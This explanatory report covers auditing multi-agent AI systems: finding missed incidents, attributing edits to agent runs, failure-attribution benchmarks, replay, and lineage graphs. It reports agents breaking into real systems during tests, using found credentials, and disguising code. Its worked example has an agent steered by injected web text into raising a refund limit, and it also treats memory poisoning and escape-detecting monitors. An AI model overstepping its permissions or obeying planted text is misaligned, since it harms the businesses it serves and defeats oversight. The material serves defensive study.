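Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, roughly 3,400 times as many as before. The transcripts included training runs, tests unrelated to security, and logs from agents that other agents had started. A first stage filtered for signs of internet access, such as public network addresses, and passed on 9.2 million transcripts, or about 2%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious.

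The first search missed the January incident because nobody had given the reviewer that transcript, so a better reviewer would have missed it too. Anthropic had based its list on where it believed internet access was possible, and the incidents themselves came from a mistaken belief about internet access.

The second search is much stronger evidence that nothing else serious happened, but finding all four known incidents again is only a modest test of that search. A reviewer that missed 30% of incidents would still find all four about 24% of the time. The first stage also depended on an address appearing somewhere in the transcript.

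This kind of gap is easier to find if the company's harness records every run when it starts, in a list kept apart from the transcripts. Each entry gives the agent, the owner and where the transcript will be stored. Staff can then check the transcripts against the list.

Full transcripts also let Anthropic correct its first explanation. In July it had said that the models attacked real systems because they mistook those systems for part of the exercise, which matched the models' written reasoning. Anthropic later reran the model from points in the transcript, with clearer evidence that the systems were real. In the most serious case, the model's behavior changed little until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now says it should not have made such strong claims based on the model's own account.

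### How long discovery took

| What happened | When | When the company found it | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July | 7–9 days |
| Earliest of Anthropic's first three incidents | April | 24 July | 3–4 months |
| Anthropic's fourth incident | January | August | About 7 months |

Anthropic's evaluation partner had not noticed the first three incidents either, nor had the two affected organisations that Anthropic could reach. Nobody had searched the existing transcripts for such incidents until another company's incident prompted them to. If Anthropic had deleted its test transcripts after 90 days, it would have lost the record of the January run.

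OpenAI's delay was shorter, but some of its staff had seen warning signs weeks before the attack. In late May, an internal team noticed agents using a message board. On 27 June, responders traced a security alert to agents doing the same thing, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response still did not recognize the board's significance in early July. Better logs would not have helped much here, because the people who saw the evidence did not treat it as a reason to stop.

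Both companies now try to catch such behaviour as it happens. Anthropic has added a classifier that detects attempts to escape a test environment, blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. OpenAI says its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the Hugging Face breach. That is plausible, but OpenAI made the estimate after it knew what to look for.

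### The same gaps in the refund example

Agent A loaded the instruction file at 10:10, six minutes after B changed it. If both times were estimates that could be off by a few minutes, an auditor might not be able to tell whether A had loaded version 41 or version 42, and therefore whether its $630 in refunds followed the rules in its prompt. A hash of the text A loaded would identify the version even if the recorded times were wrong.

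Tracing the $90 payment back to the supplier's page requires six records from the agents: the payment, C's read of M1, D's writing of M1, D's load of version 43, B's edit, and B's visit to the page. If each record had a 93% chance of surviving, in line with METR's sample, and losses were independent, all six would survive about 65% of the time. Real losses tend to cluster, which would leave more chains intact but make the broken ones harder to repair.

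A reset could do more damage than a few scattered losses. If D's container were reset at 10:46 to its 10:35 state, M1 would stay in the shared memory, but D's transcript would no longer show that D had loaded version 43 or written the note. If the company also waited a week to copy the memory store, and an agent gained administrator rights in the meantime, nobody could be sure that M1 still had the wording C read.

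A search for transcripts that mention version 42 would find A and B but miss C and D. Searching for every run that opened the instruction file or the shared memory would find all four, provided the company knew where all the transcripts were. If C belonged to another department that kept its own files, investigators would see a $90 payment on the bank statement but have no run to match it to. If an agent had falsified part of its transcript, the bank statement would still show what the company had really paid.

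An AI analyst reading C's transcript could easily accept M1 as company policy and report that C had followed the rules.

Staff in the example noticed the change after 56 minutes, when they had four payments to check. If they had taken three months, at the same rate of payments and with eight-hour working days, they would have had about 2,000 to check, plus any notes other agents had copied from M1.

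## Attributing a change to an agent

The harness's record, unlike the shared repository account, identifies B as the agent that raised the refund limit. To prevent another such edit, the company also needs to know about the web page B had read and the person who let B edit the refund rule.

### Six answers for version 42

Each row of this table is an answer to "who did it?" in a different sense. The example doesn't specify models, so suppose A and B run the same one.

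| Sense | Answer for version 42 | Main evidence | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The account that wrote | The repository account that A and B share | File history | Separate accounts |
| The agent run behind it | B's run, at 10:04 | The harness's write record | Stop the run and check its other edits |
| The model version | The version B was running, which A was running too | The record of each model call | Test the model on similar pages, or change it |
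| The principal who delegated | The company, through the employee who gave B its task | The task and any delegation record | A narrower task |
| The outside text | The supplier's web page | B's transcript | Block the page and find other agents that read it |
| The designer who allowed it | Whoever let B edit the refund rule without approval | Permission settings and their history | Require approval for that line |

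All six answers can be true at once. If a company attributes the change only to the supplier's page, it will block one website, but every other page will still be able to affect the refund rule through B. If it attributes the change only to B's run and restarts the agent, the new run will have the same model, task and permissions as the old one.

The records identify the account and the run, but the role of the outside text is an inference. Even confirming that the text caused the change would not show whether the change was authorized because, as Wang and colleagues point out, a tool's output can influence a decision without justifying it.

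### Tying an edit to one run

The simplest way to tell A's writes from B's is to give each run its own credential, which the harness creates when the run starts and revokes when it ends. The 10:04 write would then carry B's credential. This proves that B wrote the line only if no other agent could have obtained that credential. Agents in the Hugging Face break-in used credentials they had found, so the harness should attach the credential to each request itself and keep it out of the prompt and any file that an agent's commands can read.

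A shared service can also identify the caller from its credential instead of relying on the identifier the caller supplies. *Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) describes MemClaw, a commercial memory service that many agents use at once. Requests pass through a gateway, a program in front of the memory store. The gateway removes any identifier the caller supplied, looks up which agent the credential belongs to, and adds that agent's identifier to the request. An agent holding B's credential therefore cannot sign a note as D.

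The researchers wrote 50 chains of four notes each, in which every note cited the one before it, and MemClaw returned the correct writer for every note. This result shows that the service keeps the names it receives. The test did not cover impersonation, since no writer tried to pass as another.

MemClaw also shows how such a design can fail. If a customer uses a key that belongs to the whole organisation, the gateway cannot identify the agent, which is the same problem as with the shared repository account. An operator with enough privileges can also reassign a note to a different agent, which changes the agent identifier stored with it. If somebody reassigned note M1 from D to C, an auditor who read only that field would look in the wrong transcript. The service should store the original writer in a separate field that reassignment does not change.

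In a more surprising failure, the gateway correctly identified an agent, but another part of the service ignored that identity. When an agent requested a note by its number, the software checked only that the agent belonged to the right organisation. An agent with low privileges could therefore read notes from another group of agents. The operator fixed the fault the day after the measurements, and all 36 further attempts by such agents failed.

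Signed delegation records the principal as well as the agent. The principal signs a short statement, for example that B's run may edit the opening hours until 18:00, and the agent presents it with each request. Anyone with the principal's public key can check that the statement is genuine and unaltered. The wording is usually the weak point. If the company had signed "B may edit the instruction file", the signature on version 42 would be valid, but the edit would still lack permission, because the web page would have steered B into using its delegated power. A narrow statement would have let the harness block the edit, but somebody has to write one for each task.

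Teams without these tools can at least keep a careful log. *Beyond Memory* (Moreira and Sweet, 2026) describes a template for project notes that people and coding agents maintain together. Every log entry starts with the line "by: person via agent". The agent takes the person's name from the settings of Git, the version-control program, rather than making one up. Each entry goes into its own commit, so Git's "blame" command, which shows the commit that last changed each line, gives a separate record for each entry.

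Line-by-line history of the instruction file solves one problem from the refund example. In version 43, it would trace the opening hours to the human editor and the $500 limit to the earlier commit, so nobody would have to assume that the editor had approved the limit. But anyone who controls the computer can change the name in Git's settings, and the agent writes its own attribution line. The "via" part of that line names a product such as Claude Code or Cursor, so two agents running the same product for the same person would have identical attribution lines. A later commit that only reformats the file can also be recorded as the source of every line it changes.

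### Standards for agent identity

Standards bodies are mostly adapting existing login systems. The OAuth protocol lets a person give a program limited access to an account held elsewhere. In 2020 the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) published an extension, OAuth 2.0 Token Exchange, in which a token can name both the person and the program acting for that person. These entries can nest, so a token could show that an employee delegated to B, which then delegated to a helper. Under the standard, services should base access decisions on the current actor and treat earlier ones as information only, but an auditor would want to keep the whole chain.

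The OpenID Foundation's white paper *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025) argues that agents should act under delegated authority that identifies them, rather than logging in as their users. It says that long chains of delegation, especially between organisations, still need work. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a concept paper for a project on agent identity and authorisation.

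Shah and Kathrotia cite a design for a national system in China that would link every agent to a verified legal person or organisation. Two public agencies would each hold part of the link, so an investigator would need to compel both to learn who owned an agent. This would help a company that had received a harmful message from a stranger's agent, but it would not help with version 42, because the company in that case already knows that it owns B.

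### Finding the step that caused a failure

Researchers on failure attribution try to find the step in a run, often a long way back, where things went wrong. Most of them use Who&When, a benchmark that Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, built from 184 logs of failed runs by groups of agents. Its central idea is the decisive error. Let Z(τ) be 1 if a run τ fails and 0 if it succeeds, and let τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾ be the run that would have followed if agent i had acted correctly at step t. The error is decisive if

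Z(τ) = 1 and Z(τ⁽ⁱ'ᵗ⁾) = 0

When a run has several decisive errors, the benchmark counts the earliest.

Three experts labelled the logs by reading them and judging what effect a correction would have had. This took about 84 hours, and the experts were unsure of 15–30% of their first labels, which they settled by discussion. The researchers tried three ways of using a language model to identify the responsible agent and the exact step: reading the whole log at once, going through it one step at a time until the model found a mistake, and repeatedly choosing the half of the log that contained the mistake. The best accuracy was 53.5% for the agent and 14.2% for the step.

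*AgenTracer* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained a small model to find the step that caused a run to fail, using more than 2,000 examples made in two ways. For failed runs, a model that knew the right answer proposed a small correction at each step in turn, and the software reran the rest, stopping when a correction led to success. For successful runs, the software spoiled one step and kept the example if the run then failed. Training gave partial credit for guesses close to the right step. The trained model found the exact step in 20.7% of the logs from a hand-built system and 37.3% of those from automatically generated systems.

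The labels from failed runs may be wrong for two reasons. The correcting model had instructions not to give away the whole solution, but a correction that hinted at the answer could make a run succeed even if the corrected step had little to do with the failure. The method, as described, also tested each correction with only one rerun, so a lucky rerun could produce a wrong label.

In *Aegis*, Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2025) produced 9,533 failed runs by inserting errors into successful ones, either altering what an agent read or replacing what it wrote. A run's label can include several faulty agents, which suits shared instructions better than assuming that every failure has exactly one.

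Another approach, FAMAS, needs no training. It repeats a task many times and looks for actions that turn up more often in failed runs than in successful ones. *Who is Introducing the Failure?* (2025) reports that on Who&When, FAMAS identifies the responsible agent with 57.6% accuracy and the responsible step with 29.4% accuracy. An auditor could use this method for a routine task that agents carry out every day, but would struggle to apply it to an edit that happened only once.

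The best results of 2026 come from methods that first work out how the steps depend on each other. *DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) has a model draw two kinds of link between steps. One kind follows the system's rules, such as the link between a tool request and its result. The other connects a step to earlier content it used. The model then marks suspicious steps, traces where their errors came from and where they spread, and chooses among the candidates. In one log, an agent fetched a table that ranked the film *Demon Slayer* tenth. Four steps later, another agent misread the table and put the film ranked just below it in the top ten instead, and the final answer repeated the resulting miscount. DeFA chose the step with the misreading, as the experts had.

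A link between two steps does not show which of them was at fault. *BLADE* (Guo, Long and Zhang, 2026) therefore checks how each step used its source and whether it introduced an error, passed it on or repaired it. In the refund example, B introduced the error when it treated a supplier's page as company policy. Agent A passed it on by following the file, and D passed it on by copying the limit into M1. On the hand-built system's logs, BLADE found the exact step in 24.1% of cases with no extra evidence, 27.6% with the links, and 31.0% with both the links and the checks.

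The table compares results over all 184 logs. For AgenTracer and BLADE, it combines the two sets of logs in proportion to their size.

| Method | Responsible agent | Exact step |
|---|---|---|
| Best of the first three methods | 53.5% | 14.2% |
| FAMAS | 57.6% | 29.4% |
| AgenTracer | 64% | 32% |
| BLADE | 64% | 47% |
| DeFA, with its best model | 72.3% | 52.7% |

Part of this progress comes from the models and the form of the question. When Deng and colleagues had three 2026 models read each log in one pass, the models found the exact step 14.7–17.9% of the time. The same one-pass approach scored about 42% in the BLADE tests, which used a model that assigns a probability to every step instead of writing an answer. BLADE's design added only about five percentage points.

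Many of the misses are close. In the DeFA tests, the one-pass readers were within one step of the right answer about 46% of the time. A miss by one step matters little to investigators, who would read the neighbouring steps anyway, unless another agent took the neighbouring step.

### What the scores are worth

DeFA does much better on Who&When Pro, a newer and larger benchmark, where it identifies the exact step of the error in 80.3% of 300 text runs. Who&When Pro contains 12,326 failed runs, according to *ReCast* (2026). The benchmark's makers planted an error in each run and kept only the runs where the error turned success into failure. This makes the labels more certain than expert opinion, but it may also make the errors easier to spot.

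Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, found strong evidence of such clues. They built a simple word-counting classifier that processed each step separately. It found 95–100% of the planted errors in the two Who&When Pro systems that record agents' reasoning. In one of these systems, the reasoning also stopped right after the error in nearly every run. Models trained on the error labels scored almost perfectly, then lost 31–99 percentage points when the researchers added ordinary reasoning to the later steps. Models without this training lost at most nine, so this clue probably doesn't explain DeFA's score, which came from general-purpose models.

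The word-counting classifier is worse at finding natural errors, which agents make on their own, than planted ones. On another benchmark, AFTraj, it found 65.7% of planted errors and 20.0% of natural ones, while GPT-4.1 found 48.1% and 54.5%. Their overall scores were the same because of the benchmark's mix of planted and natural errors. On Aegis, blaming every agent almost matched GPT-4.1 on a measure that gives partial credit, but it named exactly the right set of agents in only 1.5% of cases, against 20.7% for GPT-4.1.

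None of these benchmarks tests unauthorised edits. They start from a failed task, whereas B may well have finished its task. Unauthorised edits could be easier to audit, because a fixed rule can detect the bad outcome (the limit rose without approval) without knowing the correct answer to the task. Good records help even more, since they already contain many of the links that DeFA and BLADE have to infer. A system that works from a transcript and is right about half the time can help an auditor decide what to read first, but the company shouldn't discipline an employee or sue a supplier based on its output.

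### Changing one step and running again

Counterfactual replay tests a suspected cause by restoring the agent's state just before a chosen step, changing one thing, letting the agent continue and comparing the outcome with the original. *Causal Agent Replay* (Shah, 2026) provides open-source software that can force a different action, replace a tool's result, edit the earlier conversation or swap the model. The software can also rerun the model from that step without changing anything, which shows how much the outcome depended on the decision made there.

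For version 42, investigators could restore B's prompt at the moment it received the supplier's page and run B from there 20 times. They could then remove the sentence about refunds from the page and run B another 20 times from the same point. If B raised the limit in 14 of the first 20 runs and none of the second 20, that would be strong evidence that the sentence influenced the edit. B might still sometimes make the edit without the sentence, because zero out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 16%.

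The repetition is necessary because models choose their words partly at random. Even at the setting meant to remove randomness, companies that host models usually cannot guarantee the same output twice. The arithmetic varies slightly with the other requests a server is handling. Some of the newest models do not offer that setting. An investigator who runs a model on their own machine, with one request at a time and a fixed random seed, can repeat a run exactly. For hosted models, Shah's software reports how often a replay matched the original actions.

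Randomness can also make an irrelevant early step seem important. If the agent decides again at step 3, it also decides again at every later step, so the outcome may change because of a later decision. Shah therefore picks the latest step at which deciding again still changes the outcome. In a demonstration, a customer's message contained a planted instruction to issue a full refund. The software picked the step where the agent decided to obey, not the later call that paid the money.

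Who&When's rule selects the earliest decisive error, so the two rules can identify different steps in the same run. An investigator tracing a mistake's origin would prefer the earliest error, while an engineer placing an approval check might prefer the last point where it could have worked.

The number of model calls required limits how widely anyone can search. Rerunning from every step of an n-step run, K times each, takes about Kn²/2 calls, or roughly 400,000 for 200 steps and 20 repetitions. Testing one suspected page near the end of the run might take a thousand, so it makes sense to use the records to choose which page to test and replay only that part of the run.

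The investigator also needs the same model that B used. If the provider has since replaced it, a replay shows what the new version would do with the old prompt. That is useful to know before restarting the agent, but it is weak evidence about what happened at 10:04. A replay also must not pay real refunds, so it needs stand-ins for the payment system and a saved copy of the supplier's page as B saw it. Shah's software does not handle tools with real side effects.

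### When no single edit is enough

Suppose one agent adds a line to the instruction file that lets repeat customers have refunds without approval. Later, another agent changes the definition of a repeat customer to anyone who has placed an order. Together the two edits remove the approval rule for everybody, though either alone would have done little harm. Undoing either edit would restore most of the protection, so both count as decisive. Who&When's rule would attribute the failure to the first agent because its edit came first, even though that edit might have been sensible at the time.

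The opposite case is worse for that rule. Suppose two agents had each written the $500 limit into a different file, and either file was enough to change what the other agents did. Undoing either edit alone would make no difference, so under that rule, neither agent would be responsible.

There is some evidence that faults combine. *VERSE* (2026) planted faults in runs that had succeeded. Two faults together made 81.0% of the runs fail, more than either fault did alone.

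The Shapley value, a method from game theory for dividing a joint result among those who contributed to it, gives a fairer split. Call the two edits 1 and 2, and suppose that each agent, if it decided again, would make the same bad edit 30% of the time. Let v be the chance of a bad outcome when some edits stay as they were and the agents decide the others again:

- neither edit kept: v = 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09
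- only edit 1 or only edit 2 kept: v = 0.3
- both kept: v = 1

Keeping edit 1 raises the chance by 0.21 if edit 2 is not kept, and by 0.7 if it is. The Shapley value of edit 1 is the average of these, 0.455. Edit 2 has the same value, and the two add up to 0.91, the full difference between keeping both edits and keeping neither. Measuring each edit only with the other kept would give 0.7 for each, or 1.4 in total. In a simulated case with the same total difference, Shah obtained 0.44 and 0.45. The number of combinations doubles with each extra edit, so for more than a few edits the software has to estimate the values from a sample of combinations.

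This arithmetic divides causal influence, and two agents with equal shares may have behaved very differently, for example if only one had approval. A label that lists several agents can also include too many. When a run fails, Aegis names every agent that received a planted error, even though some may have contributed nothing to the failure.

*Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) goes further and argues that failures commonly have several valid explanations. On this view, models looked bad at attribution because the benchmarks accepted only one answer. This is probably partly right, given how often the experts who labeled Who&When were unsure. But it is unlikely to explain most of the errors, since the experts were confident about at least 70% of their labels and the first methods found only 14.2% of the steps. Either way, it is sound practical advice to collect several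 explanations, from more than one model, before settling on any.

### Copies, names and explanations

If A and B run the same model, their writing style won't reliably distinguish them. They differ in their prompts, tools and permissions. If investigators gave A's model the exact prompt B had at 10:04, it would probably raise the limit about as often as B does. Attributing the change to an agent therefore means identifying the prompt that led to it, and replacing B with another copy of the model would not help.

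Names that agents choose for themselves are poor evidence of who made a change. The signatures on OpenAI's message board were invented, so METR had to match messages to transcripts, and in Anthropic's experiment some agents disguised their code as a rival's. A harness can store such names as part of the text, but it should identify each run by the run's own number.

Sometimes no agent is at fault. If compaction had dropped the rule about refund limits from B's prompt, the software that made the summary would be at fault. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends ruling out faults in the test and the surrounding software before blaming an agent. Similarly, in a study of faulty security repairs that Shah and Kathrotia cite, the mistake rarely began at the edit that contained it, and judges agreed least about its origin when they had only the final file.

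Investigators can't ask B why it made the change, because its run has ended, and a new run that reads B's transcript can only guess at B's reasons. The reasoning B wrote at the time is not reliable either, but investigators can test it by replaying the run, as Anthropic did for its security incidents. If B wrote that it was correcting an outdated policy, they can add a note confirming that the policy is current and see whether B still raises the limit.

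### Whether to blame the agent

There is a reasonable case for holding the agent responsible. Nobody told B to change the limit, and its employer may have had no reason to expect the change. B had the rule in its prompt and could have asked a person. If investigators always look only at the employer, they may never learn that one model version makes this mistake far more often than another, and the model's developer will have less reason to fix it.

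The case for blaming the principal, here the company, starts from what blame is supposed to achieve. B cannot repay $720, and punishing a run that has already ended would achieve nothing. The company chose B's task and permissions, benefits from its work, and can quickly change the arrangement. If it could blame its software, it would have less reason to require approval for sensitive edits.

The principal doesn't control everything either. A small company cannot inspect the model it rents, and may not know that its harness drops rules when compacting a prompt. Shah and Kathrotia separate technical attribution from legal and organisational responsibility, and they cite a theorem that suggests this separation will get harder to manage. In the theorem's model of people and agents working together, no rule for assigning responsibility can meet four basic requirements at once if their combined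 autonomy passes a certain point and they influence each other in a loop. More auditing doesn't help unless somebody also restricts the autonomy. It is unclear whether any real company has reached that point, but four agents handling refunds under a written policy seem well short of it.

For version 42, the better view is that the company should be responsible to its customers and its bank for the refunds, whatever B did. It can still bring a claim against the supplier if the page contained a planted instruction, or against the harness's maker if the software lost a rule. To support either claim, the company has to find out what happened during B's run, so it needs to attribute the change to B even if it doesn't blame B for it.

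A person should make the final finding. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends storing an automated tool's proposal separately from the attribution that a person signs, and notes that adding more automated readers doesn't by itself make the result reliable. If the evidence is insufficient, the finding should stay open and state what evidence is missing. For version 42, a person could sign that B's run made the edit and that no approval existed, based on the harness's records. The supplier's page would be the probable source if replays supported that. The finding would leave open whether the supplier planted the sentence on purpose, and would list the supplier's record of who wrote the page and why as the missing evidence.

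## Tracing everything a change has touched

The finding on version 42 identifies the run that raised the refund limit. Before anybody repairs the damage, the company also needs to list the affected set, which is all the text, agent runs and actions that the change may have influenced. Some of these will turn out to be harmless.

### The lineage graph

An auditor can turn the harness's records into a graph whose nodes are file versions, memory notes, agent runs, and actions such as payments. An arrow from one node to another means the second could have taken something from the first. A read is an arrow from a text to the run that loaded it, and a write is an arrow from a run to the text it saved or the action it took. A derivation is an arrow from a text to a later one that keeps part of it, as version 43 kept the refund line of version 42.

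Each arrow has a time, because influence only moves forward. Agent C started work at 09:00 but did not read note M1 until 10:50, so a payment C made at 10:20 could not have come from the new limit. Let a(x) be the earliest time at which the change could have reached node x. Then

a(y) = min { t : an arrow x → y at time t carries the changed part, and a(x) ≤ t }

If no such arrow exists, y is unaffected. The auditor can find the whole set in one pass through the log:

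1. Mark the changed part of the bad version and the run that wrote it.
2. Go through the later records in order of time.
3. If a record has a marked input, check whether the changed part could have passed to the output. If so, mark the output. If not, leave it unmarked and note the reason.

One pass is enough because every cause comes before its effects, provided that the log has the events in the right order.

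The check in step 3 is easy if a run never received the changed text, because the hashes in its read records prove that it didn't. Once a run has received the text, no log can prove that the model ignored it, so the cautious choice is to mark everything the run does afterwards as possibly affected until somebody has a good reason to clear it.

### The affected set for version 42

| Time | Record | What the auditor marks |
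|---|---|---|
| 09:00 | C loads version 41 | Nothing |
| 10:04 | B writes version 42 | B's run and the refund line |
| 10:10 | A loads version 42 | A's run |
| After 10:10 | A pays $120, $200 and $310 | All three refunds |
| 10:30 | The human editor saves version 43 | The refund line, but not the opening hours |
| 10:40 | D loads version 43 | D's run |
| 10:45 | D writes M1 | M1 |
| 10:50 | C reads M1 | C's run from this point on |
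| 10:50 | C pays $90 | The refund |

The affected set is versions 42 and 43, note M1, agents A, B, C and D, and four refunds worth $720.

The first step marks the writer separately because no arrow leads from version 42 back to B. Whatever led B to raise the limit was probably still in its prompt afterwards, so the auditor should also check everything else B wrote after reading the supplier's page.

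The opening hours stay out of the set because comparing the two versions shows that the editor added them without changing the refund line. The repair must keep the hours. An auditor who marked whole files instead of lines would treat the hours as suspect, along with every answer an agent later gave a customer about them.

Suppose the harness logged reads of the instruction file but not reads of memory. The arrow from M1 to C would be missing, and the set would shrink to three agents and $630. The shorter list would look complete, so the company would delete M1 and stop investigating, while C still had "refunds up to $500 are automatic" in its prompt. If the company knew that its log lacked memory reads, it could assume that every run with access to the store after 10:45 had read M1. That would include C, but also every other agent that used the store that day.

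### What intrusion investigators learned

Security researchers faced the same problem long before AI agents, when they had to work out which files on a computer an intruder had affected. In *Backtracking Intrusions*, King and Chen describe BackTracker, which starts from one suspicious file or process and works backwards through the operating system's records to everything that could have affected it. They tested it on real attacks against computers they set up as bait, and it highlighted how the intruder got in.

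Such graphs quickly fill with false links. The login program on a Linux machine reads and writes a file that lists who is logged in, so every login seems to depend on all the earlier ones. BackTracker has default rules that filter out common sources of noise like this.

Taser, a later system described in *Correlating Multi-Session Attacks via Replay*, works forwards from files or processes that an investigator already suspects. It marks any process that reads a marked file, then whatever that process writes. If an intruder adds an account to the password file, Taser therefore marks nearly every program that later looks up a user. Investigators can have Taser ignore some kinds of link or whitelist particular files, but they may then miss part of the attack. Everybody reads a shared instruction file too, but an auditor can't whitelist it because it is the file under investigation.

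*Intrusion Recovery Using Selective Re-execution* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2010) presents Retro, a system with a better way of deciding where to stop tracing. Retro undoes the intruder's changes, then reruns the legitimate programs that those changes might have affected. If a program gets equivalent input without the intruder's change, Retro doesn't follow that path further. In tests on ten attacks, Retro often repaired the system without the user's help and avoided the mistakes of earlier tools. It also slowed the computer by 35–127% and produced 4–150 GB of logs a day.

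Rerunning works less well for agents because a model's output varies from run to run. If one rerun of D produced no note like M1, that would prove little.

### Ancestry as a test of trust

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *MAP-Graph*, built a shared memory that uses lineage while the agents are still working. Each memory record is a tuple

m = (id, c, o, v, d, ℓ, η)

with an identifier, the content, the owner, who may see it, its sources and parent records, an optional trust label, and other metadata. The field d makes tracing possible. When an agent writes a record based on its messages, d lists every memory it retrieved and every source it could see at that step, whether or not it used them.

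The graph has eight types of node: users, agents, tools, resources, messages, memories, claims and actions. It also has ten types of edge. Four show where content came from or went (observed from, derived from, summarised from, forwarded to), three connect content to people or agents (written by, read by, authorised by), and three record that content was checked, withdrawn or used in an action (verified by, invalidated by, used for action).

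When an agent searches the memory, MAP-Graph first removes the records that agent may not read. It then ranks the rest by how well they match the query, multiplied by a path-trust score between 0 and 1:

ρ = S · I · F · P · V · A

| Factor | Value |
|---|---|
| S, source trust | The lowest trust of any source, or 0.80 if the record has no known source |
| I, path integrity | Starts at 1; multiplied by 0.25 for untrusted or poisoned ancestry, 0.45 for private, 0.15 for revoked |
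| F, rewriting | Starts at 1 and falls slightly with each rewrite or summary, but never below 0.35 |
| P, permission | 1 if the agent may read the record, otherwise 0 |
| V, verification | 1, plus 0.05 for each highly trusted ancestor, up to 1.20 |
| A, writer's reliability | 0.95 by default |

Before an agent answers or acts, a gate checks the memories it is relying on. The highest-scoring memory must reach at least 0.30 for a simple answer, 0.60 for an ordinary action and 0.85 for a high-risk one. The gate also blocks any high-risk action that relies on a memory with untrusted, private or revoked ancestry.

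For M1, the supplier's page is an untrusted ancestor. Even with every other factor at its highest value and the writer at the default, M1 would score only 0.25 × 1.20 × 0.95 = 0.285, too low to support even an answer. But if the harness had failed to log where D got the limit, M1 would have no known source and would score about 0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76, less a small deduction for rewriting, which is enough for an ordinary action. Giving a record a higher score because its lineage is missing is a serious weakness, and a company that copied the design should score records without a source much lower.

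MAP-Graph marks the descendants of a bad record and keeps them in the graph with their links, while the gate restricts their use. This is the right rule for an investigation, because deleting M1 would remove the link between C's $90 payment and version 43.

The researchers tested the design on 2,700 synthetic tasks in office work, software and research. In each task, four agents worked in turn and proposed an action. The right decision was to allow the action, block it, check again or remove private details. The table compares MAP-Graph with four of the seven other systems in the test.

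| System | Exact decision correct | Unsafe actions | Poisoned-memory attacks that succeeded | Harmless tasks allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No memory | 40.4% | 28.8% | 33.6% | 84.3% |
| Plain shared memory | 40.9% | 28.4% | 30.9% | 88.8% |
| Ancestry check before high-risk actions only | 51.1% | 21.2% | 22.2% | 88.1% |
| Labels on each record, no ancestry | 46.4% | 20.8% | 36.4% | 88.0% |
| MAP-Graph | 72.7% | 1.5% | 0% | 90.2% |

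The most useful comparison is with the system that had labels but no ancestry. It had the same kinds of information about each record as MAP-Graph but did not check the record's parents, and it let poisoned memories through more than a third of the time. MAP-Graph's headline success rate of 95.0%, against 74.7% for the best alternative, counts any safe intervention as a success, so it is a more lenient measure than the exact scores. Of MAP-Graph's 737 wrong decisions, 601 were safe but not ideal, 95 interfered with harmless tasks, and 41 allowed something that should have been stopped.

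Removing the permission filter raised the success rate slightly, to 96.0%, but let through every attempted unauthorised read. The extra information helped the agents, and the gate stopped most of the bad actions that might have followed. A company that measured only results would conclude that the filter was harmful.

These results show that ancestry helps when the trust labels are right. The benchmark supplied those labels, so it did not test whether software can recognise an untrusted page. The tasks came from templates, the actions were simulated, and each system ran once. The main tests used a small model, Qwen2.5-7B. With another small model, GLM-4-9B, the system without ancestry succeeded more often (88.9% against 86.3%), although MAP-Graph still made more exact decisions and fewer unsafe ones. MAP-Graph also cleared its graph after each task, so the test did not cover a note like M1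 that stays in memory for months.

### A test on a live memory service

The MemClaw evaluation by Margalit and colleagues comes closer to everyday use because it ran on the live service. Each of its 50 chains described a made-up technical incident in four notes: an observation, a hypothesis, a fix and a check that the fix worked. The test software fetched the last note and followed the parent links back to the first. It rebuilt every chain and identified the correct writer of each note, with a median delay of about 0.3 seconds per note. A perfect score on 50 chains is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 93%.

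Earlier runs had lost some chains because MemClaw rejects writes above ten per second, and when it rejected one note, the test abandoned the rest of that chain. The researchers fixed this by slowing down their software. In a busy company, the harness would need to retry rejected writes and log each rejection, or the lineage would have gaps at the busiest times.

The writers in this test named each note's parent themselves, so the result does not show whether MemClaw could find a link that nobody supplied. D did not record a source for M1, so the harness would have to add the link from its own record of what D had loaded.

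The test also exposed the access fault that let agents with low privileges fetch other groups' notes by number. The fault is worse in a store that records lineage, because every parent link contains the number of another note. Since the repair, MemClaw responds to a forbidden request as though the note did not exist. This is sensible for security, but an auditor with limited access could mistake a note they aren't allowed to read for one that somebody deleted, so the auditor needs a credential that covers every group.

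Another fault came from the order of two checks. MemClaw first rejects any new note that is nearly identical to an existing one, and it checks for contradictions with older notes only after saving the new one. But contradictory notes are often nearly identical. If staff tried to correct M1, "refunds up to $500 are automatic", by adding "refunds up to $50 are automatic", the first check could reject the correction as a duplicate and leave M1 in force.

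In the test, MemClaw rejected 206 of 400 writes as duplicates. Some were probably rejected because the generated notes were too alike, so the rate in real use may be lower. In all 90 cases where MemClaw accepted both contradictory notes, it correctly marked the older one as outdated. Margalit and colleagues suggest checking for contradictions first when a note states a fact in structured form.

The same group built the service and the test. They used a single customer account and didn't compare MemClaw with anything else. The faults they reported are more convincing than the perfect scores, because they had little reason to exaggerate the faults.

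### Marking too much or too little

*Autonomous LLM Agent Worms* (2026) calls it undecidable in general whether a model has used a text it read, meaning that no procedure can answer the question correctly in every case. The paper proposes marking everything an agent writes after reading suspect text, and letting only a check outside the model remove the mark.

With a complete log, this rule misses nothing, but the marks spread fast. Suppose 1% of the notes in a shared memory are marked. Each agent run reads five notes at random and writes a new one, and the next round of runs reads only the new notes. The share of new notes that are marked rises to about 5% after one round, 22% after two, and 72% after three. By then the affected set is almost useless to the company for deciding what to repair.

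Marking an output only if it contains something from the suspect text would miss the $90 refund. The note M1 affected whether C paid without asking, but the payment consists of an amount and an account and contains no words from the note.

In *Ghost in the Agent*, Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026) seek a middle ground between these extremes with an auditing tool called NeuroTaint. It records where text came from, including across sessions, and looks for signs of that text in later actions: a planted marker, shared wording or a similar meaning. If it finds none, it shows a model the agent's history with the suspect text replaced by something neutral, and asks whether the agent would still have acted the same way.

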